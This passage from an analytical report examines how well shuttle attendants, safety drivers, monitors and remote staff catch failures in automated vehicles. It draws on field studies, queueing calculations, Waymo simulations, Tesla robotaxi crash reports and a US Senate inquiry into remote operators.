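Aniculaesei and colleagues tested the cage on a one-eighth-scale model car on a laboratory track made of mats, and then on a full-sized electric van on a test track in Brunswick. In the laboratory, the cage stopped the car when there were obstacles or when leaves covered the camera. On the test track, the researchers drove the van at a stationary object at 5 to 20 metres per second and covered the camera with a translucent bag. The cage detected both problems, although the researchers first had to adjust the safe zone and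 filter out false lidar points.

The van reportedly requested the emergency stop "1 m before impact". Taken literally, that would be too late. Stopping within 1 metre requires a deceleration of about 1.3 g from 5 metres per second, which is more than ordinary tyres can normally manage, and about 20 g from 20 metres per second. The phrase may refer to the gap left after braking.

The tests show that the concept can work, but the researchers report no figures for how often the cage missed an obstacle or stopped needlessly, or for how long operators took to respond. They also checked the mode-switching logic with a program that searches every possible state for errors, assuming negligible delays in the link and the sensors.

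The cage might also miss the tail-lift. It relies on the van's own lidar, so both the cage and the driving software could miss a steel edge that returns too few points, and filtering out stray points might make this more likely. The cage should do better when the sensors detect the obstacle but the software still plans a path into it.

On a shuttle, each false alarm would also cause a hard stop with people standing in the cabin, a problem that parcel delivery doesn't have. The researchers call their approach "graceful degradation", but in these tests the vehicle went straight from normal driving to an emergency stop, and any gradual steps came afterwards. They want a later version to switch to the limited mode first and steer gently around an obstacle. That would be easier on passengers, but the operator would have to start supervising while the vehicle was still moving.

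### Waiting for a free operator

When a vehicle calls for help, the person responsible for answering may be busy with another. *The work organization in teleoperated driving* (Grabbe, Brettschneider and Bengler, 2024) reports that two companies have assumed one person can look after ten shuttles. Suppose each shuttle sends one request an hour and a request takes three minutes on average. The ten requests would then keep the person busy for 30 minutes of every hour.

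One might expect short waits from someone who is free half the time. But requests come at random moments, and some take much longer than three minutes. The simplest model of a queue gives

mean wait = share of time busy / (requests the person could handle per hour − requests that arrive per hour)

= 0.5 / (20 − 10) hours = 3 minutes.

This formula somewhat overestimates the wait, because a shuttle already waiting for help does not send another request. The last column of the table corrects for this.

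| Shuttles per person | Workload as a share of the person's time | Mean wait, simple formula | Mean wait, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25% | 1 min | 0.7 min |
| 10 | 50% | 3 min | 1.9 min |
| 15 | 75% | 9 min | 4.2 min |
| 20 | 100% | Grows without limit | 8.3 min |

Waits increase much faster than the number of shuttles. Sharing the work shortens waits considerably. By the simple formula, the mean wait is about one minute when two people jointly monitor 20 shuttles, compared with three minutes when each monitors ten separately.

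A shuttle stopped behind a parked van can usually wait two or three minutes, but the operator needs a way to put urgent requests first, such as when a shuttle has stopped on a level crossing or is blocking an ambulance.

Any such wait is too long to avoid a collision, since a shuttle at 18 km/h covers 900 metres in three minutes. If the same person must also watch for silent failures, about half of those failures will happen while they are busy with another shuttle. Even if they missed only 20 percent of failures when free, they would miss 60 percent overall (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2). Grabbe and colleagues note that a co-worker could take over the watching in the meantime, but someone has to be available.

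Very high ratios of vehicles to remote operators are possible only if nobody watches the vehicles continuously. Grabbe and colleagues summarise a calculation by Goodall in which fewer than 400 remote operators could replace 3.9 million Uber drivers, or nearly 10,000 vehicles per operator. The calculation assumes that operators would see a vehicle only when it requested help, that this would happen once every 17,847 km, a rate that Waymo reported, and that each request would take one to ten minutes.

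Operators will also answer some requests wrongly. Grabbe and colleagues use general estimates of human error, ranging from 1 to 30 percent, for choosing between possible paths or intervening in a manoeuvre. At ten requests an hour, an operator would give between about one and 24 wrong answers in an eight-hour shift. The estimates do not come from people supervising vehicles, and only some of the wrong answers would be dangerous.

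Both queue calculations assume that requests are independent, but Grabbe and colleagues warn that bad weather can make many vehicles need help at once. If a snow shower stops all ten shuttles, the last one waits 27 minutes. MITRE (2025), a US non-profit research organisation, recommends staffing ratios that can change with conditions, which here requires having extra staff available before the snow begins.

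## Field studies of shuttle attendants

These experiments mostly tested students and ordinary drivers, whereas field studies observe attendants doing the actual job, on public streets with passengers on board. Most field studies cover a handful of attendants for a few hours or weeks, which is too little to record many dangerous failures, so they are better evidence of what attendants do all day than of how often attendants miss a failure.

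### Eight attendants in Linköping

The most detailed study is *Exploring the operator experience in automated shuttles* (Ahlström, Weidel and colleagues, 2025). It covers all eight attendants in Linköping, Sweden, where three shuttles run a 3.7 km route through a university campus and a nearby suburb. The attendants were bus drivers who averaged about 15 years' experience and had four days of extra training designed by the shuttle makers. They spent 60 percent of their working days on the shuttles and the rest driving city buses or trams.

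In May 2021, each attendant wore eye-tracking glasses for three laps in the first hour of an afternoon shift and three laps in the last. Electrodes recorded their heartbeat and blinking, and they rated how sleepy they felt every five minutes. For two months in 2023, the attendants, one of them new, wore wristbands that tracked their sleep. They also rated their sleepiness and stress before and after each shift.

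For the eye-tracking part, the researchers chose six places on the route, including bus stops, zebra crossings and junctions, and decided in advance which directions an attendant had to check at each. At one stop beside a cycle path, for example, an attendant pulling out had to look ahead, behind and to the right. The researchers then went through the video glance by glance.

| Direction | Needed looks that attendants left out, on average | Range across places and hours |
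|---|---|---|
| Ahead | 3% | 0–21% |
| Left | 21% | 13–38% |
| Right | 38% | 17–63% |
| Behind | 58% | 27–94% |

The figure for looking ahead is a simple average of the results for each place. Attendants nearly always looked ahead, which is how they would see a tail-lift across the lane. The looks they left out matter more when a shuttle pulls out from a stop, turns or crosses a cycle path.

At one junction, the shuttle has to give way before turning right, and it relies on the attendant to confirm that nothing is coming. Attendants did not look left on 22 percent of passes in the first hour and 38 percent in the last. Some may have cleared the shuttle to go without looking both ways, but the researchers did not match glances to clearances. Each percentage is also based on only 24 passes, from eight people driving three laps each, so it could easily change by chance.

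Attendants spent 5 percent of their time looking at the shuttle's display and 3 percent looking at their phones. The display helps them foresee a hard stop and slow the shuttle beforehand. But it shows only what the vehicle has detected, so it would not show an obstacle that the vehicle failed to detect.

Attendants' phone use reached about 10 percent of the time at one bus stop, where the shuttle was docking. Ahlström and colleagues think attendants saved their phones for when they had attention to spare, since they hardly glanced at them elsewhere. Their figures only partly support this, because in the last hour attendants also spent 7 percent of their time on their phones at a place with a zebra crossing. Some of this was for work, and one person could account for much of it.

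### What a missing glance means

An attendant may see a cyclist from the corner of the eye, or notice movement in a mirror, without turning to look, and eye tracking cannot detect this. A recorded glance also does not prove that the attendant took anything in. The Gothenburg drivers, for example, drove into an obstacle they were looking at. No dangerous event happened during the recorded hours, so the study cannot provide the probability that an attendant would miss one.

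The study also lacks a comparison with ordinary driving. The same eight people may skip some of these looks when they drive a city bus, in which case part of the shortfall would not be due to automation. Over a whole day, perhaps nobody makes every look that the researchers list as necessary.

Ahlström and colleagues suggest that attendants may have left out looks because they relied on the shuttle, because they could not stay attentive for so long, or both. Their results give some support to the first reason, since attendants worn down by a long shift should have left out more looks in the last hour than in the first. Averaged over all the places, they left out 58 percent of the looks behind in the first hour and 57 percent in the last. The share rose from 21 to 22 percent for looks to the left and fell from 40 to 36 percent for looks to the right.

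Hourly averages could hide a decline within each hour, which is when the vigilance decrement develops. But the shuttles had been running for over a year by then, and habits formed over that time would look the same at the start and end of a shift. Eye tracking from the attendants' first weeks would have helped to distinguish between these explanations, but nobody recorded any.

### Rested attendants in a best case

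The attendants' sleepiness was low but rose during each hour of driving. On a nine-point scale, where 7 means sleepy but not struggling to stay awake, ratings climbed by about one point in 50 minutes and never went above 7. Blinks grew longer and heart rates fell, both also signs of tiredness. Ratings in the last hour of the shift were not significantly higher than in the first. The attendants had a compulsory break between the two drives, so the rise within an hour probably wears off with rest.

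In the two-month records, attendants had slept less than six hours before 27 percent of their shifts, but only about 1 percent of their sleepiness ratings reached 7. They never reported being stressed.

These ratings could still slightly understate sleepiness, because attendants gave them only before and after the shift, so a sleepy hour in the middle would not show up. A model based on sleep, time of day and time on task estimated that sleepiness peaked above 7 in 4 percent of shifts. In a questionnaire, two of the eight attendants said that severe sleepiness at the wheel had made driving difficult or forced them to stop at least once a month over the past year, though the question also covered buses and trams.

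Ahlström and colleagues call their results a best-case scenario. The employer had picked the attendants from a pool of bus drivers for their good health and dedication, planned their shifts well, and let them take short breaks when needed. A city-wide service might not be able to provide the same conditions. Even these rested attendants skipped over half of the looks behind, so programmes against fatigue are unlikely to solve the problem alone.

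The study also includes reports of incidents outside the recorded hours. Shuttles had run red lights and hit obstacles fast enough to knock sensors loose. Attendants had fallen when shuttles braked hard because of oncoming traffic. Ahlström and colleagues conclude that the shuttles still need a supervisor and that the supervisor sometimes fails to step in. One well-documented case would support both points, but the reports do not include how often these incidents happened or whether the attendant had time to act.

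### Everything else an attendant does

Carriero, Crabtree and colleagues (2020) found in *Rider trust and the role of the operator in automated shuttles* that the attendant on a University of Utah shuttle spent more time talking with riders than doing anything else. The shuttle ran a half-mile loop with three stops. Over four weeks, the researchers collected 306 survey responses and analysed video of 19 people who rode more than once. The attendant worked to win riders' trust, which was useful because riders who had been through an emergency stop rated the experience worse.

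Repeat riders chatted more, so the video may overstate how much attendants usually talk. It is also unclear how much talking harms supervision. In the laboratory, an occasional easy question made people better at spotting hazards, while continuous extra work made them worse at catching the automation's failures. Chatting about the weather may keep attendants awake, but turning round to explain a sudden stop takes their eyes off the road.

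Schuß and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Operator Influence in Automated Urban Shuttle Buses*, describe a wider range of duties at two services in the Bavarian towns of Kelheim and Kronach. They interviewed two chief attendants, spent 12 hours on board with three others, and sorted the work into six roles, including "technician" and "psychologist".

Much of the attendant's work involves people outside the shuttle. Drivers behind hesitate to overtake even though the shuttle is very slow, so the attendant waves them past. Other drivers stop although they have the right of way, and the attendant signals them to go. When someone has parked in the shuttle's path, the attendant asks them not to do it again.

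Inside the shuttle, attendants calm nervous first-time riders, often with a joke, and explain why the shuttle has stopped. They tell passengers to fasten their seat belts and not to eat. They also clean the sensors, move small obstacles and steer the shuttle back onto its exact path with a joystick, which takes experience.

Only the role that Schuß and colleagues call "driver" involves watching the road for the automation's mistakes. Some of the other duties also make the ride safer. Making sure passengers wear seat belts, for example, protects them in a hard stop that no attendant could prevent. But these duties compete with watching the road. An attendant who is signalling to a car behind has to look away from the road ahead.

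An attendant told Schrank and colleagues that attendants on the service in Hamburg's HafenCity district, one of the three services around the city, usually worked in pairs so that one could look after the passengers while the other drove. This is close to the two-person crew that Templeton recommends for test cars, but it doubles the wage bill.

Attendants also face physical strain. Those at the Hamburg-area services made 41 comments about workplace ergonomics, 40 of them negative. One attendant asked for more breaks because having to be ready all the time was stressful.

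Fox and Martelaro (2025), in *Real-world observations and human factors evaluation of AV shuttle operations*, found similar problems at a company that runs shuttles in several US cities. The seats gave poor support, and attendants kept having to twist around to see. They often had to raise their arms to use the display, which made their inputs less accurate over time. At one site with complicated traffic and frequent interventions, attendants said the work was mentally and physically tiring.

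The two researchers also watched staff in the company's remote operations centre, who often had more than ten windows open. Urgent alerts made no sound and appeared only in one tab of one program. The shuttle's emergency call button connected passengers to an overseas support centre instead of the team watching the shuttle.

Fox and Martelaro's findings show a weakness in the set-up, but they do not give a failure rate because the study does not report how many alerts the staff missed. It is plausible that staff would miss some. In a test of a collision warning system on Canadian buses, which Fox and Martelaro also observed, drivers often did not see the visual alerts and reacted to a sound that came later.

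### How often attendants take over and why

Researchers rode the shuttles near Hamburg for about ten hours in total and counted interventions before they interviewed the attendants. The manual share in the table excludes time when the shuttles were standing still.

| Service | Interventions per hour | Manual share of driving time | Typical reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| HafenCity, Hamburg | 6 | 26% | Wrongly parked vehicles; keeping a distance from obstacles; approving lane changes |
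| Bergedorf, Hamburg | 30 | 9% | Approving moves at junctions; restarting after abrupt braking; obstacles close to the route |
| Lauenburg | 23 | 13% | Letting oncoming traffic pass; wrongly parked vehicles; reaching the stop at the transport hub |

HafenCity, the service with the fewest interventions, had the most manual driving. Its attendants drove manually for about 11 minutes of every hour, or 100 seconds per intervention, compared with less than 4 minutes, or 8 seconds per intervention, in Bergedorf. The Bergedorf shuttle could steer around obstacles by itself, so the attendant often only had to give approval. Intervention rates are a poor basis for comparing services because they count pressing a button the same as driving around a van.

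HafenCity's attendants also reported the most mental effort, at 79 on a scale from 0 to 150, compared with 55 at each of the other services. This is weak evidence that waiting for something to happen may be harder work than intervening every two minutes, because HafenCity also had many pedestrians and cyclists, and its attendants found the system hard to understand. *Assisting the Shuttles' Automation*, a poster by Schrank and Kettwich on the three projects, reports that the attendants' tasks were otherwise very similar despite the different intervention rates.

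In Kelheim and Kronach, the shuttles ran in manual mode about half the time, according to figures the service providers gave Schuß and colleagues. Wrongly parked cars were among the most frequent reasons for unplanned stops. The shuttles averaged around 3 mph, and impatient drivers and cyclists who overtook them sometimes cut in so closely that they triggered an emergency stop.

Hong and colleagues list oncoming traffic, parked vehicles and pedestrians as the most frequent reasons for the Fairfax shuttle's stops and manual manoeuvres. They could find no reason for many other stops and manoeuvres. Roadside plants may explain some of these, because the shuttle can register new growth as an obstacle, and falling leaves can also stop it. According to the maker's user guide, rain and snow may slow or stop the vehicle, and slippery ground can trigger emergency stops.

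Attendants in Fairfax made more soft stops and drove manually around obstacles more often as the months went by. Attendants in Ann Arbor, Michigan, also intervened more often over time, mainly to make the ride more comfortable.

The Fairfax data contain some evidence of problems that attendants did not prevent. At least once a week, the shuttle was still in a junction when the light turned yellow or red, even though a system at the junctions could extend the green phase by up to 15 seconds. The team identified 41 safety-critical events in seven months, none of them a crash. Some of these were conflicts that other drivers caused, so the total does not measure how often attendants failed to intervene when they should have.

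Such events were most frequent at places with a right-turn lane, while attendants made more soft stops near left-turn lanes. Hong and colleagues suggest that attendants may pay less attention on right turns because these are easier, but they did not measure where attendants were looking, so this is a guess. The Linköping attendants also skipped looks to the right more often than looks to the left, though mostly at other kinds of places.

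### What routine takeovers teach

An attendant in Bergedorf who intervenes 30 times an hour gets plenty of practice with the controls, stays close to them, and often has reason to look outside. Attendants in Kelheim and Kronach also learn to think ahead. Where the shuttle is programmed to stop at a junction, they check the junction early and switch to manual mode if the way is clear. Attendants who work this way are unlikely to be asleep or absorbed in a phone when something goes wrong.

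However, attendants get nearly all of this practice when the shuttle is too cautious. It stops for parked cars, leaves and sometimes nothing, and the attendant gets it moving again. Even the soft stops in Fairfax mostly kept the shuttle from braking too hard. In a dangerous failure, the shuttle usually keeps going when it should stop. Attendants who have watched it brake for twigs have good reason to expect it to brake for larger obstacles, such as a steel tail-lift.

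Routine interventions also far outnumber dangerous failures. If a shuttle has one dangerous failure per 1,000 km, as in the earlier example, an attendant will encounter one about every 77 hours of driving. At the rates observed around Hamburg, the attendant will make between 500 and 2,300 routine interventions in that time. In the baggage-screening game, people found common items easily but missed most of the very rare ones.

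Frequent takeovers may therefore make attendants faster at using the joystick but no faster to suspect that the shuttle is making a mistake. None of the field studies tested this. A researcher could stage both kinds of failure on a closed course, comparing attendants from a service where takeovers are frequent with attendants from one where they are rare. If routine practice carries over, the attendants used to frequent takeovers should handle both kinds better.

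### Whether to keep the attendant

According to the Volpe Center's *Low-Speed Automated Shuttles* (2018), the labour cost of attendants may make shuttles uncompetitive with ordinary vehicles with drivers, and removing the attendant is a key part of the business model for some planned services.

To illustrate the financial incentive to replace onboard attendants with remote supervisors, suppose an attendant or driver costs €30 an hour. That is €2 per passenger on a shuttle carrying 15 passengers an hour, compared with €0.50 on a bus carrying 60. If one remote supervisor at the same hourly cost looked after ten shuttles, the cost would fall to €0.20 per shuttle passenger. The real saving would be smaller, because somebody still has to clean the sensors and rescue a shuttle stuck behind a parked car.

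Fox and Martelaro presented their work at the legislative conference of the Amalgamated Transit Union, which represents transit workers in North America. Transport workers' unions have an interest in keeping staff on board, and research of this kind can help their case. Fox and Martelaro call operators "an essential safety layer", but add that poor interfaces, high workload and weak training can make them less effective. They did not measure how many failures attendants catch, so "essential" is their judgement.

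The value of attendants in caring for passengers is easier to document. Schuß and colleagues, and Carriero and colleagues in Utah, saw attendants reassure and inform people throughout the day. A voice or a face on a screen could take over part of this work. In the Bavarian study, people shown four possible replacements liked a human assistant on a screen and a hologram best. Neither could help up a passenger who has fallen or lead people out of a smoke-filled cabin. This is a strong argument in principle for keeping attendants, but the field studies recorded no emergency in which an attendant changed the outcome.

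Passengers seem divided about whether attendants matter. In an online survey by Schuß and colleagues, 48 percent considered the attendant's presence important and 44 percent did not, but 68 percent said they would ride without one. The respondents' median age was 24, and the percentages suggest that perhaps only 25 people answered these questions. The survey is weak evidence about the older or disabled passengers who may need an attendant most.

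The two sides are partly arguing about different jobs, hosting passengers and supervising the software. Evidence that passengers need a host on board does not show that the host can catch the software's errors. It may even suggest the opposite, because attendants who spend more time on passengers spend less time watching the road. An operator could keep a host on board without making that person supervise the vehicle, but only if the vehicle were safe enough unsupervised.

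Ahlström and colleagues do not think the current shuttles are ready to run without attendants, though they expect that the attendant's role may soon become obsolete as robotaxis increasingly run without safety drivers. In 2018, the Volpe Center said the path to removing attendants was unclear, particularly in complex surroundings or with passengers on board. Operators want to remove attendants to cut costs, but the potential savings are not evidence that doing so is safe. To judge that, an operator would have to know how many of the attendants' interventions prevented harm.

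## Operating records of test fleets and robotaxi services

Companies that test or run automated vehicles have driven millions of miles, far more than any researcher has observed. Their records should contain enough dangerous failures to show how often supervisors miss them, but the failures supervisors catch and the ones they miss appear in different reports.

### Catches in one report, misses in another

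California requires companies that test automated vehicles on its roads to report disengagements. These reports include failures that a safety driver caught, as well as precautionary disengagements and false alarms. Failures that nobody caught in time appear in crash reports if they ended in a crash, along with crashes that no supervisor could have prevented. Missed failures that did not end in a crash appear in neither report. Estimating the probability that a supervisor misses a failure requires counts of both caught and missed failures for the same vehicles, period and kinds of failure.

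Suppose two fleets each report ten crashes that a supervisor could have prevented. Supervisors caught 990 other dangerous failures in the first fleet and ten in the second. The miss probability is therefore 1 percent in the first fleet and 50 percent in the second, although both report the same number of crashes.

### Reaction times of test drivers

Some companies also reported how quickly their safety drivers took over. Favarò and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,143 such takeovers from four companies, whose averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds, according to Liang and colleagues. Liang and colleagues calculate an overall average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the average in the pooled takeover experiments.

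The overall average of 1.14 seconds mostly reflects the quicker companies. A plain average of the four companies would be 1.40 seconds even if three of them had averaged 0.83 seconds, so the overall average must give more weight to companies with more takeovers. The slowest company can have supplied at most 14 percent of the takeovers.

These times probably make safety drivers look better than they are. A reaction time has to be measured from a signal, such as a takeover request, and there is none when a driver spots a silent failure unaided. As in the simulator studies, the average leaves out anyone who never reacted. The companies may also have started timing at different moments, which could explain part of the nearly fourfold difference between them.

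Liang and colleagues interpret the gap between these figures and those from the experiments as a sign that real cars and simulators give different results. But the test drivers were also expecting trouble. A shuttle operator that planned for a takeover time of 1.14 seconds would therefore be assuming that an attendant helping a passenger is as ready to take over as a test driver at the wheel.

### What would have happened without the safety driver

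Disengagement reports don't show whether the vehicle would have crashed if the driver had done nothing. In *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data*, Schwall, Daniel and colleagues (2020) simulated whether Waymo's vehicles would have touched anything if the automation had stayed on when safety drivers took over. The data cover 6.1 million miles around Phoenix, Arizona, nearly all driven in 2019 with a safety driver at the wheel.

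They counted 18 actual contacts and 29 simulated ones. At face value, these counts mean that safety drivers prevented 29 of 47 contacts, or 62 percent. Allowing only for chance, the true share could be anywhere from about 47 to 74 percent.

The 62 percent is not the share of avoidable contacts that the drivers prevented, because the 18 actual contacts include some that no driver could have prevented, such as being hit from behind while stationary. If, hypothetically, 12 of the 18 were unavoidable, the drivers would have prevented 29 of 35 avoidable contacts, or 83 percent. The simulated contacts are also uncertain, because they depend on assumptions about how other road users would have reacted and Waymo had an interest in the result.

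Nearly all of the 47 events involved another road user making a mistake or breaking a traffic rule. A car that cuts in or runs a red light gives the safety driver a visible reason to act, so these events are a poor guide to silent failures that give no such cue, such as a shuttle failing to detect a tail-lift on an otherwise quiet street.

Safety drivers rarely had a contact to prevent. The 29 in 6.1 million miles amount to one per 210,000 miles. At an assumed average of 20 mph, a full-time safety driver would prevent about one contact every five years. Drivers would have taken over much more often, but nearly always when the simulation predicted no contact.

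A shuttle operator could use the same method on a small scale. If the shuttle saved its sensor data from around each time an attendant stopped it, engineers could replay the scene and check whether the software would have braked. This would separate stops that corrected a software failure from precautionary ones. To find failures that the attendant missed but that had no consequences, someone would also have to search the recordings of uneventful driving.

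### Seventeen crashes with a monitor on board

The best public record of what supervisors failed to prevent comes from Tesla's robotaxi service. It began in Austin, Texas, in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each carrying an employee called a safety monitor, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). Jacobs's *Tesla Robotaxis are crashing more often than human drivers, data shows* places the monitor in the front passenger seat, which makes the job more like a shuttle attendant's than a safety driver's. Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* places the monitor behind the wheel in two of the crashes, so the seat may have varied.

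Companies have to report certain crashes of automated vehicles to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. For almost a year, Tesla withheld its descriptions of its robotaxi crashes as confidential business information. In May 2026 it released the descriptions for all 17 crashes reported up to then, all of which happened with a monitor on board. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes* and Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, list the crashes one by one.

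| What happened | Crashes | Tesla's speed | The monitor's part in the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit the Tesla | 8 | 0–6 mph | None before the impact; one later reported pain |
| The automation drove into a stationary object | 5 | 1–18 mph | None |
| A remote driver hit a fixed object | 2 | 8 and 9 mph | Had asked for remote help |
| A dog ran into the road | 1 | 27 mph | None |
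| A tyre burst on uneven pavement and then hit a kerb | 1 | 17 mph | None |

The monitor does not brake, steer or press a stop control in any of the 17 descriptions. Tesla wrote the descriptions, and each is only a few sentences long, so Tesla could have left out a late attempt to stop the car.

The monitor could have done little in the eight crashes that others caused. In six of these, the Tesla was standing still. In another, it was moving forward at 2 mph in a turning lane when an SUV hit it from behind. Electrek suggests that the car's excessive caution may have contributed to that crash, but pressing a stop button would not have made it less likely.

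The collisions to examine for misses are the five in which cars hit stationary objects: a metal chain at the entrance to a parking lot, a trailer hitch sticking out into a street, the bed of a parked tow truck, a wooden utility pole and a kerb. Like the tail-lift in the earlier example, the chain and the hitch are narrow objects that a supervisor might assume the car has detected.

The low speeds gave the monitors a chance to intervene. At 6 mph, a car whose supervisor takes two seconds to respond needs about 6 metres to stop, and it covers nearly all of that before the brakes come on. But the car had reached the chain straight after a left turn across traffic, when the monitor had good reason to be watching oncoming cars. It touched the tow truck with its left mirror, on the opposite side from the front passenger seat. It hit the pole and the kerb while reversing, and the attendants in Linköping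 made fewer than half of the backward glances they needed to.

Monitors may also have let some of these happen because a car moving towards a kerb at 2 mph is unlikely to hurt anyone, and none of the five caused an injury. Even so, a monitor who waits to see whether the car will stop for a chain has the same expectation that led drivers to hit the obstacle on the Gothenburg test track.

Five apparent misses ended in a reportable crash. Crash reports cannot show how many similar collisions the monitors prevented. The monitors missed 10 percent if they prevented 45, but only 1 percent if they prevented 495. To determine which rate is closer, Tesla would need to publish the monitors' interventions in enough detail to identify those made in dangerous situations.

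### Crash rates for a car and its monitor

Journalists compared Tesla's crash rate with that of human drivers before the crash descriptions were public. Fortune (2026) divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes to get one crash per 57,000 miles. It compared this with one minor collision per 229,000 miles of ordinary driving, a figure from Tesla's own safety reports. Jacobs compared nine crashes in 500,000 miles with a human rate of one police-reported crash per 500,000 miles, or one crash per 200,000 miles after adjusting for unreported crashes.

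Based on their dates and report numbers, the 14 crashes appear to be the first 14 of the 17. Other road users caused six of them. In five, the automation drove into a stationary object. Counting only those five, there was one crash per 160,000 miles, which is nearly three times the distance between crashes in the headline figure.

Neither rate is fairly comparable with the human benchmarks. The benchmarks include crashes that somebody else caused, which the lower rate excludes. The higher rate includes minor incidents that few drivers would report to the police, such as a pedicab clipping a stationary Tesla's mirror. With only five events in 800,000 miles, the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from one per 69,000 miles to one per 490,000.

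A crash rate measures the combined performance of the car and its monitor, whichever crashes are counted. The same car without a monitor would have had at least as many crashes, unless the monitors' interventions caused some. A high crash rate therefore cannot show whether the software failed often or the monitors missed much of what they should have caught.

### After Tesla removed the monitors

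Tesla began removing monitors from some cars on January 22, 2026. By November, it had filed 43 robotaxi reports with NHTSA, 19 involving a car with a monitor and 24 a driverless one, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of the company. The driverless reports rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August, then fell to six in September.

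Most of the 43 crashes happened at walking pace or slower. The median speed before impact was 1 mph, according to AutoGuide's *NHTSA Reports 8 Tesla Cybercab Crashes, Including One At High Speed*, and the highest was 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. In one of the newer crashes with a monitor on board, a Cybercab (Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi) drove into a large water-filled pothole in a parking lot.

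Motorhead puts Tesla's driverless distance at nearly 2 million miles through September, or about one crash per 83,000 miles, compared with Fortune's figure of one per 57,000 miles with monitors. Tesla had newer software by then and could choose where to run without a monitor, so the lower crash rate doesn't show that the monitors were useless. A fair test would run the same software on the same streets with and without a monitor.

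The distance is uncertain. Tesla reported more than 3.11 million driverless miles from January to mid-October. If both figures were right, the cars would have driven over a million miles in about two weeks.

Tesla also reported no injuries in those miles. But in September, a Tesla robotaxi carrying two riders in Dallas drove over a pothole at about 29 mph, and one rider claimed to have sought medical care (The Machine Record, *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash*). Motorhead counts one driverless crash with a hospitalisation that month, probably this one. Tesla may not count an unconfirmed claim as an injury.

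Four other Cybercab crashes, all in September 2026, involved prototypes with steering wheels and test drivers. They happened in Philadelphia, Austin, Tampa and Lehi, Utah, the first at 53 mph on a highway. Tesla filed them as Level 2 crashes and again withheld the descriptions, so the public cannot learn whether the drivers tried to intervene.

The filing category also affects which crashes an analyst finds. NHTSA acknowledges that companies have reported Level 2 systems as fully automated and fully automated systems as Level 2, and is working with them to correct this. Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026) points out an inconsistency within a single report, on a June 2026 crash in an Austin parking lot. The description says the Tesla "came to a stop" before an SUV reversed into it, but the form lists the Tesla as backing.

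### What seven companies disclosed about remote staff

Once the monitor has left the car, the remaining staff work remotely. In February 2026, US Senator Edward Markey asked seven companies how their remote staff work. Six said that these staff only advise the vehicle, according to his office's *Remote Back Seat Operators*. For example, Interiano (2026) explained in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the automation in Aurora's trucks acts on a suggestion only if it can do so safely.

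| Company | One-way delay | Remote driving | Shifts and breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora | Not given | No | 12-hour shifts; lunch and other breaks |
| May Mobility | 0.10–0.14 s; worst case 0.5 s | No | Just under 7 hours of active work; 10-minute break for every 75 minutes worked |
| Motional | 0.30 s from vehicle to person, 0.08 s back | No | Not given |
| Nuro | 0.20 s | No | Not given |
| Tesla | Not given | Yes, up to 10 mph | About 7.5 hours of active work; lunch and two 15-minute breaks |
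| Waymo | 0.15 s in the US, 0.25 s abroad | No | Typically 9-hour shifts; staff can log out when tired |
| Zoox | Worst case 0.33 s | No | Regular breaks; no times given |

Markey's office regards the range of delays as a serious risk, but concedes that nobody has established what delay makes remote assistance dangerous. Delay is less dangerous in remote assistance than in remote driving. Waymo's overseas staff receive images a tenth of a second later than its US staff, but Waymo says answering a request takes seconds in all. Most of that time must be spent reading the scene and choosing an answer. A vehicle is still a hazard if it acts on old advice without checking the road again first.

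Another objection in the report is that Waymo's staff in the Philippines, about half of the total, need only a local driving licence. Waymo replied that it trains them on the traffic rules of the places they serve, retrains all agents every six months and leaves complex emergencies to a team in the US. It also cited an outside audit of the programme's training and procedures, but disclosed no error rate from it. A count of wrong answers from each site would be better evidence of how well the staff do the job than where they are licensed.

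### Seventy people and three thousand vehicles

Waymo has around 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of more than 3,000 vehicles, or about one agent for every 43. If the agents watched for silent failures by checking each vehicle for one second in turn, they would have about a 3 percent chance of catching one, based on the earlier calculation.

Waymo stated in its letter to Markey that its agents do not monitor vehicles with the expectation of noticing when to intervene, and that vehicles' requests to agents are not designed for avoiding collisions in real time. The vehicle sends a question, an available agent answers it, and the agent returns to the pool. According to Waymo, the vehicle has usually resolved the question before the answer arrives.

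Nobody can therefore catch a silent failure, and the miss probability for such failures is 100 percent by design. Waymo's case for safety has to rest on how rarely the vehicle fails. The company claims that its vehicles had 90 percent fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same areas, over 127 million driverless miles. If that is right, it shows that a sufficiently reliable vehicle can do without a supervisor, but it is not evidence that a shuttle operator can use one remote person to make up for less reliable software.

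All seven companies refused to disclose how often remote staff step in. Markey's office argues that the public needs this number to judge how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo answered that the raw number of requests would mislead, because the vehicle also sends requests when it could proceed confidently alone. May Mobility said that its rate changes constantly and that companies count differently. Both companies also called the figures confidential.

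The objection about raw numbers is reasonable, since a request is not a dangerous failure. But Markey had also asked for the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's plan, which would have addressed much of that objection. Motional instead reported that unusual stationary obstacles accounted for about 90 percent of its remote interactions in 2022 and now account for about 6 percent. Without totals, this could mean that requests about obstacles have almost disappeared or that other requests have multiplied.

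The staffing figures are consistent with very different rates of requests. Waymo's vehicles drive more than 4 million miles a week, or about 24,000 an hour. If each request takes an agent 30 seconds, the fleet makes one about every 6 miles if the 70 agents are busy half the time, and about every 280 miles if they are busy 1 percent of the time.

The companies have better data. Waymo measures whether its agents' answers are correct, May Mobility keeps a database of interactions, and Tesla audits a sample of help requests. They could use these records to calculate how often staff give wrong advice and how often the vehicle rejects it.

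Every company told Markey that its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice. His office doubts this because federal investigators found that a Waymo vehicle passed a stopped school bus after a remote agent gave it wrong information. This case shows that the safeguard can fail, though it may still work most of the time.

### Five crashes under remote control

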